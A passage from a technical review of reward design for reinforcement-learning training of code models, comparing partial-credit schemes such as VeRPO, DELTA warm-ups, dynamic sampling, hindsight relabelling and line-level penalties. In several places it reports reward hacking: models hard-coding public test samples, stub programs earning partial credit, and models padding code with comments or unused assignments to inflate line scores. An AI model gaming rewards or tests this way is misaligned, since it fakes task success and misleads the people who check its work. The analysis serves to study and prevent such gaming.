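wⱼ = exp(−αρⱼ) / (N(ρⱼ) + δ)

The numerator makes rarely passed tests worth more. With α = 2, the value Wang and colleagues used, it ranges from 1 for a test that no program passes to 0.135 for a test that every program passes. The denominator corrects for the number of tests. N(ρⱼ) is roughly the number of tests with a pass rate close to ρⱼ, including test j itself, and δ is a small constant. To calculate it, VeRPO adds up a bell-shaped function of the distance to every test's pass rate:

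N(ρⱼ) = Σₖ exp(−(ρⱼ − ρₖ)² / 2σ²)

The width σ is half the standard deviation of the pass rates for that problem. A program's local reward is the sum of the weights of the tests it passes.

In the example with ten tests, σ is 0.16 and the two clusters lie 0.8 apart, so they have almost no effect on each other. N is therefore 8 for each easy test and 2 for each hard one. An easy test gets exp(−1.8)/8 = 0.021, and a hard test gets exp(−0.2)/2 = 0.409.

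| Reward | Eight easy tests passed | Four easy and two hard tests passed | All ten passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pass rate | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1 |
| MiMo's strict rule, two equal levels | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| MiMo's soft rule, two equal levels | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| VeRPO's numerator alone | 1.32 | 2.30 | 2.96 |
| VeRPO's local reward | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Here the numerator alone would have reversed the order. Wang and colleagues give an example where it does not, with 100 easy tests that 95% of programs pass and 10 hard tests that 20% pass. One program passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, and another passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones. The numerator alone gives the first program 13.5 and the second 10.9, but dividing by N gives the first 0.13 and the second 0.41.

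With α at 2, the numerator gives a hard test at most e² (about 7.4) times the weight of an easy one. When more than 90% of a problem's tests are easy, they outnumber the others by more than nine to one, so their combined weight is still greater. A larger α would raise the limit, but dividing by N removes the dependence on the count.

Easy tests also affect the baseline that VeRPO subtracts from each program's reward. In a second example, there are again 100 easy tests but only one hard test, which four in five programs fail. A program that passes the hard test and 90 of the easy ones scores 14.17 with the numerator alone. This is just below the group's mean of 14.38, so training makes the program less likely. With the full weights, it scores 0.81 against a mean of 0.28 and gets a clear positive advantage.

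Few programs may pass a test because its expected answer is wrong rather than because it is hard. Correct programs then fail the test, which raises its weight, and any program that reproduces the error earns that higher weight. Wang and colleagues trained on a filtered and verified part of TACO, which should limit this risk. On a noisier collection, the weighting could do more harm than a plain pass rate.

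### Adding the outcome back

In the table, the program that fails four easy tests gets 92% of the local reward for a full pass. Passing those four tests would add only 0.08, so the local reward provides little incentive to produce a fully correct program.

VeRPO therefore adds a second reward, which a rollout earns only if it ends in a full pass. In multi-turn training, the model can write up to four programs per rollout, one per turn, and it sees the results of running each failed program before trying again. A rollout that succeeds on turn n earns 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.95 on the first turn and 0.81 on the fourth. A rollout that never succeeds earns 0.

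The two rewards have separate baselines:

advantage of a turn = (outcome reward − group mean) + β × (local reward − mean over all turns in the group)

β is 1, and VeRPO does not divide either part by a standard deviation. In the example, a full pass on the first turn now totals 0.95 + 0.98 = 1.93, compared with 0.90 for the program that fails four easy tests.

VeRPO also scores each turn separately. The Stanford repair controller could accumulate bonuses by postponing submission, but a VeRPO model does not earn a larger total reward by taking more turns, and a late success earns less.

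Now take the two-sum group with one correct program, ten list-of-slots programs that fail only on the negative number, and five programs with the KeyError. Eleven of the sixteen programs pass each of the first nine tests, and only one passes the tenth. These are the advantages in single-turn training, none of them divided by a standard deviation:

| Program | Pass rate | VeRPO's local reward | Local and outcome rewards together |
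|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | +0.38 | +0.91 | +1.80 |
| Each list-of-slots program | +0.28 | +0.02 | −0.04 |
| Each KeyError program | −0.63 | −0.23 | −0.29 |

VeRPO almost eliminates the push that the pass rate gives the list-of-slots programs. It gives most of the reward to the test with the negative number, which is the only test that separates the correct program from the ten near misses.

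The weights work less well in an all-fail group. In a group of fourteen KeyError programs, one list-of-slots program and the stub, two programs pass the stub's two tests, one passes the next seven, and none passes the last, so the pass rates are 12.5%, 6.25% and 0. Because σ shrinks with the spread of the pass rates, VeRPO treats these as three separate difficulty levels and gives each a similar total weight. The stub's reward rises from 20% to 29% of what a full pass would earn, while the list-of-slots program's falls from 90% to 63%. The group contains no evidence about which tests are really hard, but the formula still weights them by differences of one program in sixteen. Wang and colleagues used groups of ten, which make single-turn pass rates even coarser.

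The KeyError program passes no tests, so no weighting can give it any reward. In multi-turn training, it can still get credit if the model sees the error and corrects the lookup on its second turn. Both turns then share the outcome advantage, so the first program becomes more likely along with the second. That credit comes from the outcome reward, and ordinary GRPO also gives it in multi-turn rollouts.

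### Gains over outcome-only training

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 7,436 TACO problems and tested it on six benchmarks, which range from short functions to Codeforces problems. With one turn, VeRPO's pass@1 averaged 1.26 points higher than GRPO's with an outcome-only reward. When training and testing allowed four turns, the lead was 3.12 points. The largest gain was on Codeforces, from 31.61% to 40.44%.

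Wang and colleagues also compared VeRPO with AceCodeRM-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reward model from the AceCoder project, trained on pairs of better and worse programs. In single-turn training, the model trained with AceCodeRM-7B scored 2.18 points lower than the one trained with VeRPO, and therefore about 0.9 points lower than the one trained with the outcome-only reward. In multi-turn training, the AceCodeRM-7B run collapsed after about 190 steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reward model's scores became unreliable once the model being trained began to write programs unlike those in the reward model's training data. Computing VeRPO's weights also takes far less time than running a second large model, at about 0.1 seconds per training step, or less than 0.02% of the total time.

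In multi-turn training with the outcome-only reward, all rollouts received the same reward in 60–70% of groups. VeRPO kept this share below 25% for most of training. The share includes groups in which every rollout succeeded, and VeRPO can give different rewards within those groups too, because some rollouts need more turns than others. So the drop doesn't show how many all-fail groups became useful. A plain pass rate would also have reduced the share, and Wang and colleagues say that having fewer same-reward groups doesn't guarantee better training.

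Zheng and colleagues' repeat runs varied enough that the single-turn gain could be chance, and *VeRPO* reports no repeat runs. Based on that variation, VeRPO's multi-turn gain on LiveCodeBench, from 30.50% to 33.07%, is about two standard deviations of the difference between two runs. The gain on Codeforces is much larger, at nearly nine points, but the paper describes training curves in which GRPO reached about 34% and VeRPO about 40%, a gap of about six points.

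In a second experiment, with Qwen3-4B, VeRPO again beat GRPO overall, by an average of 3.53 points on four benchmarks, but the gains were distributed differently. LiveCodeBench improved most, by 6.3 points, and Codeforces improved by only 2.9. Wang and colleagues argue that partial credit helps most on harder problems, and the large Codeforces gain for the 8B model fits that. But the gains varied so much between the two models that the result for any single benchmark is a poor guide.

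### Where the gain came from

The ablations separate the outcome reward from the different kinds of partial credit. All use multi-turn training, and the last column shows the average over the five benchmarks in the ablation.

| Reward | Codeforces | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only, with standard GRPO | 31.61% | 51.5% |
| Pass rate alone | 29.41% | 50.7% |
| Difficulty weights alone, without dividing by N | 35.23% | 51.7% |
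| VeRPO's local reward alone | 37.62% | 53.7% |
| VeRPO's outcome reward alone | 34.68% | 52.5% |
| Outcome reward plus pass rate | 35.75% | 53.1% |
| Outcome reward plus difficulty weights | 35.11% | 52.0% |
| Full VeRPO | 40.44% | 55.0% |
| Full VeRPO, dividing by the standard deviation | 38.05% | 53.9% |

Without partial credit, VeRPO still scored 34.68% on Codeforces, 3.07 points above standard GRPO. About a third of the full system's 8.83-point gain therefore doesn't come from partial credit. The two remaining differences from GRPO are that VeRPO gives less reward for late successes and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Restoring the division in the full system lowered the score by 2.39 points, so removing it may account for much of that third.

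The pass rate alone did worse than the outcome-only reward on Codeforces and on average, which agrees with Li and colleagues' findings. Adding the pass rate to VeRPO's outcome reward improved results by about one point on Codeforces and half a point on average.

The results for difficulty weights without the division by N are inconsistent. Wang and colleagues write that this version did worse than outcome-only GRPO, especially on harder benchmarks, but it scored 3.6 points higher on Codeforces. Replacing the plain pass rate with these weights raised the Codeforces score by 5.8 points without an outcome reward and lowered it by 0.6 points with one. Either the two rewards interact in some complicated way, or single runs vary by several points on this benchmark.

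The evidence for correcting for the number of tests is more consistent. The version that divides by N beat both the plain pass rate and the uncorrected weights on all five benchmarks, with or without the outcome reward. The five scores in each case come from the same trained model, so the ten results amount to only two comparisons. They are still the paper's best evidence that the weighting itself helps.

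### Why the two experiments disagree

The reweighting experiment by Li and colleagues differs from VeRPO in nearly every part of the design.

| | Li and colleagues' variant | VeRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the weights | Three models' results, fixed before training | The current group's results |
| Correction for the number of easy tests | None | Division by N |
| Separate outcome reward | No | Yes |
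| Division by the standard deviation | Yes | No |
| Attempts per rollout | One | One, or up to four |
| Model | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B |
| Repeat training runs | None reported | None reported |

Fixed weights go out of date because a test that only a tenth of programs pass at the start may be routine by the end of training. Wang and colleagues found that tests of medium difficulty did become easier during training. They did not run VeRPO with frozen weights, so their results don't show how much updating the weights contributes.

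The missing correction for the number of tests looks more important. Li and colleagues weighted each test by its level and divided by the total weight, so a level with more tests still counts for more, whereas MiMo's soft rule gives each level a fixed total. In VeRPO's ablations, the version closest to Li and colleagues' method uses difficulty weights alone, and its average was within 0.2 points of the outcome-only reward. If that comparison holds, the results of both papers suggest that extra weight for hard tests does little by itself, and that VeRPO's gain depends on its other changes.

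The two papers' results differ little in single-turn training, the setting they share. Pass@1 fell by 0.2 points in one paper and rose by 1.26 in the other, on different models and benchmarks. VeRPO's larger gains come from multi-turn training, which Li and colleagues did not try. Partial credit may help more there because a program that passes a few more tests gives the model a better starting point for its next attempt, and single-turn training has no next attempt. *VeRPO* also reports only pass@1, so its gains could hide a loss in pass@16, where the pass-rate reward most consistently lowered scores.

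*Bridging Online and Offline RL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from an independent group, has since used VeRPO as a baseline on LiveCodeBench. It compares VeRPO with COBALT, the group's own method, which trains a model to continue recorded debugging sessions.

| Method, all with Qwen3-8B | First attempt | After three revisions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, multi-turn | 28.4% | 30.5% |
| VeRPO, multi-turn | 29.1% | 33.1% |
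| COBALT | 26.8% | 34.9% |

The first two rows are the scores that Wang and colleagues published. Chen and colleagues did not train VeRPO again, so its lead over GRPO in their table is the original result, not a replication. COBALT's 1.8-point lead over VeRPO is also hard to interpret. The two methods trained on different selections of TACO problems and allowed different answer lengths, about 6,000 tokens for COBALT and 16,000 for VeRPO. The test problems may differ too, since Chen and colleagues used 175 problems from January to April 2025, while *VeRPO* describes a version of LiveCodeBench that goes back to May 2023.

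COBALT's reward combines the plain pass rate with a bonus for passing more tests than the previous attempt, but gives hard tests no extra weight. Chen and colleagues suggest replacing GRPO with VeRPO inside COBALT. That experiment would test the weighting while keeping the rest of the training fixed.

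## Starting from no successes at all

The models in the pass-rate and VeRPO experiments could already solve some of their training problems, so some groups contained a full pass whichever reward was used. A model that never writes a full pass learns nothing from the outcome-only reward, so partial credit is most likely to be necessary for such a model.

### DELTA's warm-up

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents DELTA, a set of synthetic programming problems grouped into families by solution method. The main experiment uses Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game about building factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape. One kind of node in the factory removes the colour at the front of the tape and routes the robot according to it, and another adds a colour at the end. Sun and colleagues created a new text language for the game and wrote new puzzles,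 so no model could have seen either before.

In the family called HAS, a factory must accept a robot if its tape contains a given run of colours, such as blue-red-red-red, and reject it otherwise. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the puzzles, with 128 attempts at each. In one published example, its factory rejected the robot at the first wrong colour, so it could accept only tapes that began with the pattern. The model also left out the keyword that declares a node's type.

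Training used GRPO on 742 HAS puzzles, with 48 puzzles per step, 16 rollouts per puzzle and no KL penalty.

| Reward | Result on HAS |
|---|---|
| Outcome-only from the start | No progress |
| Pass rate throughout | Rose for about 100 steps, then levelled off with full passes below 0.01% |
| Pass rate as a warm-up, then outcome-only | Full passes below 1% for about 450 steps, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

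Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise grokking, a term for when a network generalizes abruptly after a long period without visible progress. The flat period before the rise took about 32 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 processors.

The warm-up only needed to make success slightly less rare, not teach the model to solve the puzzles. Each step produced 768 programs. At a full-pass rate of 0.01%, one program would succeed every 13 steps, or about 35 over the flat stretch. Each would have an advantage of +3.87 as the only success in its group.

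The starting success rate may also not be exactly zero. If the 128 attempts were made on each of the 100 test puzzles, the 12,800 failures only rule out a rate above roughly 0.02%. The run without a warm-up may therefore have been learning extremely slowly rather than not at all. Its flat curve can't show which, because the successful run's curve was also flat for 450 steps.

A long plateau followed by a jump can happen without partial credit. The same model could already solve a few of the problems on simulating bouncing balls. When it was trained on those problems with the outcome-only reward, its rate of full passes jumped to about 70% near step 200.

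The warm-up failed on PREPEND, a harder family in which the factory must put given colours at the front of the tape even though its nodes can only add them at the end. The pass rate rose a little and then levelled off, and full passes stayed at zero.

### Why contest problems may differ

The same order made little difference in Li and colleagues' run on competition problems, where the model could already solve many of them and had less need of a warm-up.

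The problems it could not solve also had less in common. Every HAS puzzle needs the same scanning procedure with different colours, so one success helps with all 742. During the flat stretch, the model in effect worked on one task 21,600 times. A contest problem may need an algorithm that few others in the training set use, and Li and colleagues' models saw each problem only about 14 times. Sun and colleagues similarly point out that in large mixed collections, a model rarely gets enough attempts at any one hard problem.

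The pass rate may also be a better guide on HAS. With its syntax repaired, the factory that rejects the robot at the first wrong colour would correctly handle every tape without the pattern and every tape that starts with it. To handle the remaining tapes, the model has to send the robot back to an earlier node instead of rejecting it. In Li and colleagues' grid example, by contrast, the program that passed 84% of the tests used a method that could not be made fast enough.

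In HAS, however, a stub can also earn partial credit, because a factory that rejects every robot is right about every tape that lacks the pattern. This might explain why the pass rate levelled off so early, though the published results don't show which programs earned the credit.

Even on HAS, the model could get started without partial credit. Sun and colleagues replaced the warm-up with training on easier families, first three basic ones and then REGEX, in which the factory checks a tape against a repeating pattern. The model went on to master HAS almost completely. When they replaced REGEX with COMPR, which treats the tape as a binary number, the model's pass rates on HAS stayed low, although COMPR is about as difficult as REGEX. They still see an advantage in the warm-up because nobody has to find a suitable related family.

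### A graph search that denser rewards did not solve

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) also succeeded by using easier problems. Their task is to find a path in a star-shaped graph, where ten branches of ten nodes each lead out from a centre. The model gets a list of which nodes are connected and the name of the node at the tip of one branch. It earns 1 for writing out the exact path from the centre to that tip and 0 for anything else.

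Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never succeeded. A model that could follow a branch to its end would pick the right one by chance one time in ten, so this model must have been failing to follow branches to the end.

Prakash and Buvanesh tried four training methods. The first was Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. As expected, the model trained with it learned nothing.

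The second, VinePPO, scores each step of an answer by how much it changes the chance of success:

advantage of a step = V(after the step) − V(before the step)

Here V is the share of successes when the model finishes the answer several times from that point (three in this experiment). In two-sum, V would fall at the square brackets if some continuations from just before them used `seen.get`. If every continuation repeats the mistake, V is 0 before and after the brackets, so the advantage is also 0. On the graphs, no continuation succeeded.

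In the third method, Progress Rewards, a second model called the prover finishes the answers. Prakash and Buvanesh tried provers that solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. These gave nonzero scores to roughly half or more of the steps, so the model now had a training signal, but it still solved nothing and often filled its answers with repeated characters. They suspect the provers wrote too differently from the model for the provers' success to show which of the model's steps were useful.

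The fourth, best-of-N fine-tuning, aims for at least one correct answer among several. When nearly every answer fails, its formula gives the failures very large negative weights, which again led to repeated characters. A stronger KL penalty stabilized training but produced no successes.

All four methods worked on small graphs with three branches of three nodes, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training. This makes a simple programming error an unlikely explanation. VinePPO needed fewer iterations than Dr. GRPO on these graphs, though each iteration took about five times as long.

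What solved the hard task was mixing in easier graphs, in equal proportions, while keeping Dr. GRPO and the outcome-only reward.

| Graphs added to the hard ones | Hard graphs after training | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not solved | Nothing |
| Two branches of five nodes | Not solved | Often to try only two branches |
| Five branches of two nodes | Not solved | To look the answer up in the list |
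| Five branches of five nodes | Solved | A search that carried over |
| All three kinds | Solved | To solve every kind in the mixture |

The 65% prover, which had trained only on graphs with five branches of five nodes, is further evidence that practice on the right graphs carries over.

Prakash and Buvanesh recommend adding every easier version available, since it is hard to tell in advance which will help. Sun and colleagues are more doubtful about mixtures. The two positions are compatible because the graph mixture contained four sizes of one task and a quarter of it was the hard version, whereas a collection of unrelated contest problems has neither advantage.

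The graph results don't rule out partial credit of the kind used in DELTA. VinePPO and Progress Rewards both depend on some continuation fully succeeding, whereas a pass rate can reward a program even when no attempt has ever succeeded. The closest equivalent in the graph task would be credit for each correct node on the path, which the experiment did not include. The experiment also used one small model and one task, and Prakash and Buvanesh leave open whether the result holds for code.

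They also found that supervised training on a stronger model's solutions helped, but they think it biases later reinforcement learning towards those solutions.

### The case for keeping the outcome-only reward

Luo, Tan and colleagues kept the outcome-only reward when they trained DeepCoder-14B-Preview, an open model from the Agentica team and the company Together AI. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B*, they avoided partial rewards because these "could lead to 'reward hacking'". The models in *Agnostics* that hard-coded the public samples are an example of this risk.

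Luo and colleagues worked on the problems and tests instead. In early experiments, they found that flawed or missing tests often produced "null or misleading reward signals", which destabilized training, so they kept a problem only if its official solution passed every test. According to The Decoder's *Deepcoder 14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint*, each problem also needed at least five tests, and for problems with many tests, training used the 15 hardest. A program that fails only an easy test outside those 15 therefore still earns a reward of 1.

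After training on 24,000 problems, the model scored 60.6% on LiveCodeBench, up from 53.0%. This shows that a sparse, outcome-only reward can improve a model that already succeeds about half the time. It is little evidence that the same reward would be enough for a model that starts with no successes, where training also depends on which problems are chosen or how they are sampled.

### Larger groups and discarded ones

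For a problem that the model solves with probability p, *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the average number of samples needed to get at least one success and one failure:

E[N] = 1 / (p(1 − p)) − 1

This is 3 when p is 50%, about 10 when p is 10%, and about 100 when p is 1%. It is about 1,100 when p is 0.09%, which was Qwen3-4B's starting rate when it learned Fortran with the outcome-only reward.

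If every problem got a group of samples large enough for the hardest one, most of the samples would be wasted on easier problems. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) therefore gives harder problems more samples. The extra samples can produce a correct solution to a problem the model solves one time in a hundred, but not to one it never solves.

*DAPO* (2025) takes the opposite approach and drops problems that provide no signal because their advantages are all zero. Its dynamic sampling discards every group in which all rollouts passed or all failed, and keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed groups. Each update therefore draws on the same number of informative problems. In *DAPO*'s experiment, training reached the same performance faster with dynamic sampling.

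Discarding saves the computation of useless updates but requires more sampling. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) reports generating up to three to nine times more samples for each batch. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), dynamic sampling added over 25% to the time per training step and limited accuracy after about step 75. However, that paper's explanation involves removing correct answers from a group. *DAPO* removes whole problems, so the accuracy result may not apply to its version.

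If training discards a group of sixteen programs that all raise a KeyError, the model learns nothing about two-sum from them. It can improve on two-sum only through what it learns from other problems, so the choice of easier problems matters.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) also objects that dynamic sampling amplifies the penalties for failures much more than the rewards for rare successes, so the model learns to avoid the wrong answers it has seen rather than to strengthen the rare right one. With groups of 16 and p at 1%, a failed program's group is kept only if at least one of the other fifteen programs passes, which happens 14% of the time. A successful program's group is almost always kept. Compared with an average that includes the discarded groups, a failure's mean advantage therefore grows about sevenfold, while a success's barely changes. But the advantages within a kept group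 are unchanged and still add up to zero, so the filter doesn't alter the balance between penalties and rewards inside any one group.

### Relabelling a wrong program as a right one

Hindsight relabelling turns failures into successes by changing the task. *Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge* (Barbadillo, 2025) compares it to a journey in which someone who sets out from A for B but ends up at C has still shown how to get from A to C.

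The method suits ARC, a collection of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule that the solver must apply to a new grid. A program can express the rule. A program that turns the input grids into the wrong outputs is still a correct solution to a different puzzle, one that pairs the same inputs with those outputs.

Butt, Manczak and colleagues (2024), in *CodeIt*, used this to train a 220-million-parameter model that writes programs in a small language for manipulating grids. They first trained it on known solutions to 400 puzzles and on mutated versions of those programs. Then they repeated two stages on 400 other puzzles:

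1. The model writes up to 24 programs per puzzle, and the system runs each on the example inputs. It discards programs with invalid syntax or excessive running times and stores the rest with the outputs they actually produced.
2. The model trains on these records by learning to predict the program from its inputs and outputs. Programs that get more of the original examples right come up more often.

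The second stage is ordinary supervised training, so it computes no advantages and has no all-fail groups. After 100 rounds, the system had solved 59 of the 400 puzzles, compared with 42 for a search that mutated known programs and 6 for random programs.

Two-sum could work the same way if the task consisted only of example inputs and outputs. The stub would become a correct answer to the task of returning [0, 1] for every list. That record would be true, but the model would learn nothing from it about finding a pair. The KeyError program would leave no record, because it crashes before returning any output to relabel. For a problem stated in words, someone would also have to rewrite the statement to match what the program does.

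Barbadillo first tested relabelling on drawings. A model that had learned to draw up to five shapes received targets such as 25 coloured squares, which were too far from its training for any amount of sampling to solve. It wrote programs, trained on them paired with the pictures they produced, and tried again. It eventually drew the targets perfectly, including some with 100 squares. The procedure trained on the least accurate pictures first, but any order worked, so the model could reach its first successes without a reward.

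The gain on real ARC puzzles was smaller. Barbadillo used an 8-billion-parameter model that writes Python and allowed it 512 programs per puzzle in every condition.

| Programs before the first training round | Training rounds | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0 | 23.3% |
| 256 | 1 | 26.0% |
| 128 | 3 | 28.3% |

The five-point gain is 20 puzzles out of 400. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 collection, the approach solved none of the private test puzzles. Drawings may be a favourable case because a program that draws a few of the right squares only needs more lines of the same kind, whereas an ARC puzzle may need an idea that is in none of the wrong programs.

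### A reward for running code on ARC

Barbadillo also tried reinforcement learning and documented it in the engineering log *Iteration 24. Using RL to improve BARC induction model* (2025). The first proposed reward gave 1 point for producing code, 1 point if the code ran, and up to 1 more for the share of correct grids. A program that ran but got every grid wrong would have earned 2 points out of 3.

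The reward actually used had a much larger gap. Unparseable code earned −1, code that gave no valid output earned 0, and valid but entirely wrong output earned 1. Better programs earned

1 + 8 × (share of correct grids) + (share of correct pixels)

for a maximum of 10. The KeyError program would earn 0 on this scale, and the stub, with two tests of ten correct, at least 2.6.

The model solved the training puzzles about 12% of the time, and nearly three-quarters of its failures still produced valid output. At those rates, a stub that runs but gets every grid wrong earns a higher average reward than a real attempt if valid but wrong output is placed more than about a third of the way up the reward scale from a crash to a full pass. The proposed reward placed it halfway up, which would have favored the stub, but the one used placed it only a tenth of the way up.

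| 480 programs for each evaluation puzzle | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Programs with valid output | 70.9% | 81.9% |
| Distinct outputs, as a share of programs | 43.8% | 36.0% |
| Programs correct on the test grids | 1.7% | 5.8% |
| Puzzles solved | 22.25% | 27.0% |

The model improved, but the log has no comparison run that rewarded only correct outcomes, so the credit for code that runs may have contributed nothing. With longer training, the model collapsed into endlessly repeating phrases such as "pattern in a pattern". *Iteration 24. Using RL to improve BARC induction model* notes that such text could still earn 0 instead of −1. Barbadillo made those two rewards equal, but training still collapsed, as it did with larger groups.

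Giving programs credit for running leaves fewer of them without an output, so more can be relabelled. But the trained model also repeated itself more, and programs that produce the same output from the same grids yield few new training puzzles when relabelled.

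## Blaming the faulty line instead of the whole program

Most of the rewards described so far penalize the line that creates the dictionary in the KeyError program as heavily as the faulty lookup. Several methods instead direct the penalty at part of the program. *BoostAPR* (2026), which trains models to repair programs, argues for this because the noise in the gradient grows with the answer's length when one reward multiplies every token, although only a few lines of a typical bug fix matter.

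### A table of Python errors

When a Python program crashes, the interpreter reports the line where it stopped. RLTF (Liu et al., 2023) uses that report to decide where in the code to apply its penalty.

| Where the penalty falls | Errors |
|---|---|
| The reported line | KeyError, IndexError, TypeError, ValueError, NameError, ImportError, division by zero, unexpected end of input, most syntax errors, anything not listed |
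| The whole program | Timeouts, recursion that goes too deep, programs cut off at the length limit |
| Nowhere | Unclosed triple quotes, bad indentation |

They reason that changing the reported line will stop a KeyError from recurring, while a timeout usually reflects the logic of the whole program. Unclosed quotes and bad indentation have too many possible causes to trace to a specific line.

The penalty enters training as an extra loss term:

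L = −αR × Σ log p(token | problem, earlier tokens)

The sum runs over the tokens of the blamed line, R is −0.3, and α is the program's length divided by the line's length. If the KeyError program has 60 tokens and the lookup line has 10, α is 6, and each token of that line gets a push of −1.8. The total is −18, the same as a push of −0.3 on each of the program's 60 tokens, so the total push is the same whether the blame falls on one short line or the whole program.

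The surrounding lines are still penalized, because RLTF keeps the four-value reward and applies it to every token. From that reward it subtracts the reward of the best program the model has so far written for the problem. If that earlier program ran but failed a test, the difference is −0.6 − (−0.3), or −0.3 per token. Leaving aside the pass-rate term, the lookup line gets −2.1 per token and every other line gets −0.3. Most of the lookup line is itself correct, since the correct version also begins with `j = seen`.

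Adding the line penalty to the four-value reward raised CodeT5's pass@1 on APPS from 1.37% to 1.41%, a gain of about two problems in 5,000. With a thousand attempts per problem, the share solved rose from 18.31% to 19.32%, or about 50 more problems. Liu and colleagues say the line penalty contributed most among their rewards, which is true with a thousand attempts, but the four-value reward added more on the first attempt. The size of the penalty hardly mattered. Pass@1 was between 1.36% and 1.40% for values from −0.1 to −0.5, compared with 1.31% for a penalty of zero.

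Training the larger CodeGen model reduced syntax errors the most. Timeouts rose slightly, which the team attributes to repaired programs that now run long enough to time out. The table has to be rewritten by hand for each programming language.

### Code that never ran

*StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) masks code that could not have affected the test result, leaving its tokens out of the training update. In the paper's example, a reference solution from APPS, one test input runs only 75% of the code. The rest is in branches that this input never enters, so the result carries no information about it, but ordinary training updates those tokens too.

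In the KeyError program, every test crashes on line 4, so the last three lines never run and masking exempts them from blame. The first four lines still share the blame, including the one that creates the dictionary. If a program enters every branch and returns a wrong answer, masking exempts none of its lines.

StepCoder's other part makes success more common at the start of training. To write a long program, the model has to get many conditional statements right. If it has an even chance on each of three, it gets all three right only one time in eight. StepCoder begins by giving the model most of a reference solution and asking it to finish the rest. Once the model succeeds often enough, the starting point moves back, until the model writes the whole program. The number of stages is the square root of the number of conditional statements, rounded up, so a solution with nine of them has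 three stages, and the starting point moves back three statements at a time. The supplied code does not contribute to the update.

Two-sum shows a limit of this curriculum. The correct solution has one `if`, just after the lookup. A model that starts at the `if` is given the lookup, `seen.get(t - x)`, and practises only the last three lines. In the next stage it writes the whole function, with no help on the lookup, which it tends to get wrong.

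Dou and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct-6.7B with PPO and the four-value reward.

| Training | Full passes on APPS+ |
|---|---|
| None | 29.2% |
| PPO | 31.7% |
| RLTF | 32.7% |
| PPO with masking | 34.6% |
| PPO with the curriculum | 35.5% |
| PPO with both | 36.1% |

Masking and the curriculum each helped on their own, but their gains overlap. With masking added to the curriculum, the system solved about 11 more of roughly 1,840 problems, a difference that chance could easily produce. On the 140 competition-level problems, plain PPO solved 7, PPO with masking alone solved 10, and PPO with the curriculum solved 12, with or without masking.

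The breakdown by error type doesn't show whether masking reduces crashes, because it counts runtime errors and failed tests together. StepCoder reduced compilation errors, which are counted separately, but both it and the other models had more failures in the combined class than compilation errors. Dou and colleagues say future work should concentrate on runtime errors.

### A score for every line

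An error report shows where a program stopped, and coverage shows which code ran, but neither measures whether a line was good. In *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a process reward model to estimate this. The model scores a program after each line by whether the code so far could still become a correct program.

One method labels the training data by cutting a program off after some line and having the model being trained write up to 20 continuations. If any of them passes every test, the text up to that line is labelled correct. A binary search then finds the first line after which no continuation succeeds.

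For the KeyError program, which has seven lines, the search starts at line 4. No continuation from there succeeds unless it defines the function again, because the loop has already crashed. The search then checks line 2 and line 3, and some continuation succeeds from each. Lines 1 to 3 get +1 and lines 4 to 7 get −1. The search has identified line 4 as the faulty line in three checks, without using the error message.

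These labels depend on what the model can already do. If each continuation of a sound plan has a 10% chance of succeeding, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 succeeds. With a 1% chance each, this falls to 18%, so the procedure usually labels a sound plan as wrong. Every line gets −1 on a problem the model never solves.

The trained scores then served two purposes. As dense rewards, they added a small amount at the end of each line:

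λ × (score of the program up to that line) / (number of lines)

The scoring model was the starting point for PPO's critic. The two tasks are similar, because whether the beginning of a program can still lead to a full pass is a rough version of what the critic predicts.

Dividing by the number of lines is meant to stop the model from gaming the reward by writing more high-scoring lines. The shaping theorem doesn't rule out this kind of gaming, because the rewards are the scores themselves, not the changes in score from one line to the next.

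Even after the division, the model padded its programs with comments, which are much easier to get right than code. Ten comments before the faulty lookup would raise the KeyError program's average label from −1/7 to +9/17. Dai and colleagues therefore gave comments a label of 0, which makes the padded average −1/17. This is still slightly better than −1/7, because the same total is divided by more lines. Ten unused assignments would still raise the average to +9/17.

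The weight λ is a third precaution. It is 0.25 when the program fails and 0.025 when it passes, so a failing program gets a reward of at most 0.25 and a passing one gets at least 0.975.

The team trained a small in-house ByteDance model on a collection that included about 30,000 programming problems.

| Use of the line scores | LiveCodeBench | Internal benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 31.8% |
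| Starting value function only | 28.2% | 31.4% |
| Dense rewards only | 28.9% | 32.3% |
| Both | 29.8% | 35.8% |

Each of the two headline gains amounts to about ten problems, out of 612 and 245 respectively. On LiveCodeBench, the improvement came entirely from medium-difficulty problems, where the score rose from 7.2% to 12.0%. Scores on easy and hard problems fell slightly. One would expect the labels to be most informative on medium problems, since the model can complete some beginnings of programs and not others.

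Which programs the scorer trained on mattered more than the headline results suggest. The best results came from using only failed programs with a salvageable beginning. When the scorer trained on all the labelled programs, the final model scored 26.9% on LiveCodeBench, below the 28.2% it reached without any line scores. Two other selections also fell below 28.2%. On the internal benchmark, all four selections beat the baseline. Because the selections were compared on the same two benchmarks as the headline results, the best selection's scores are probably somewhat inflated.

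The scores helped on answers longer than 100 tokens but made little difference or did slight harm on shorter ones. A program as short as two-sum would therefore be a poor candidate for them.

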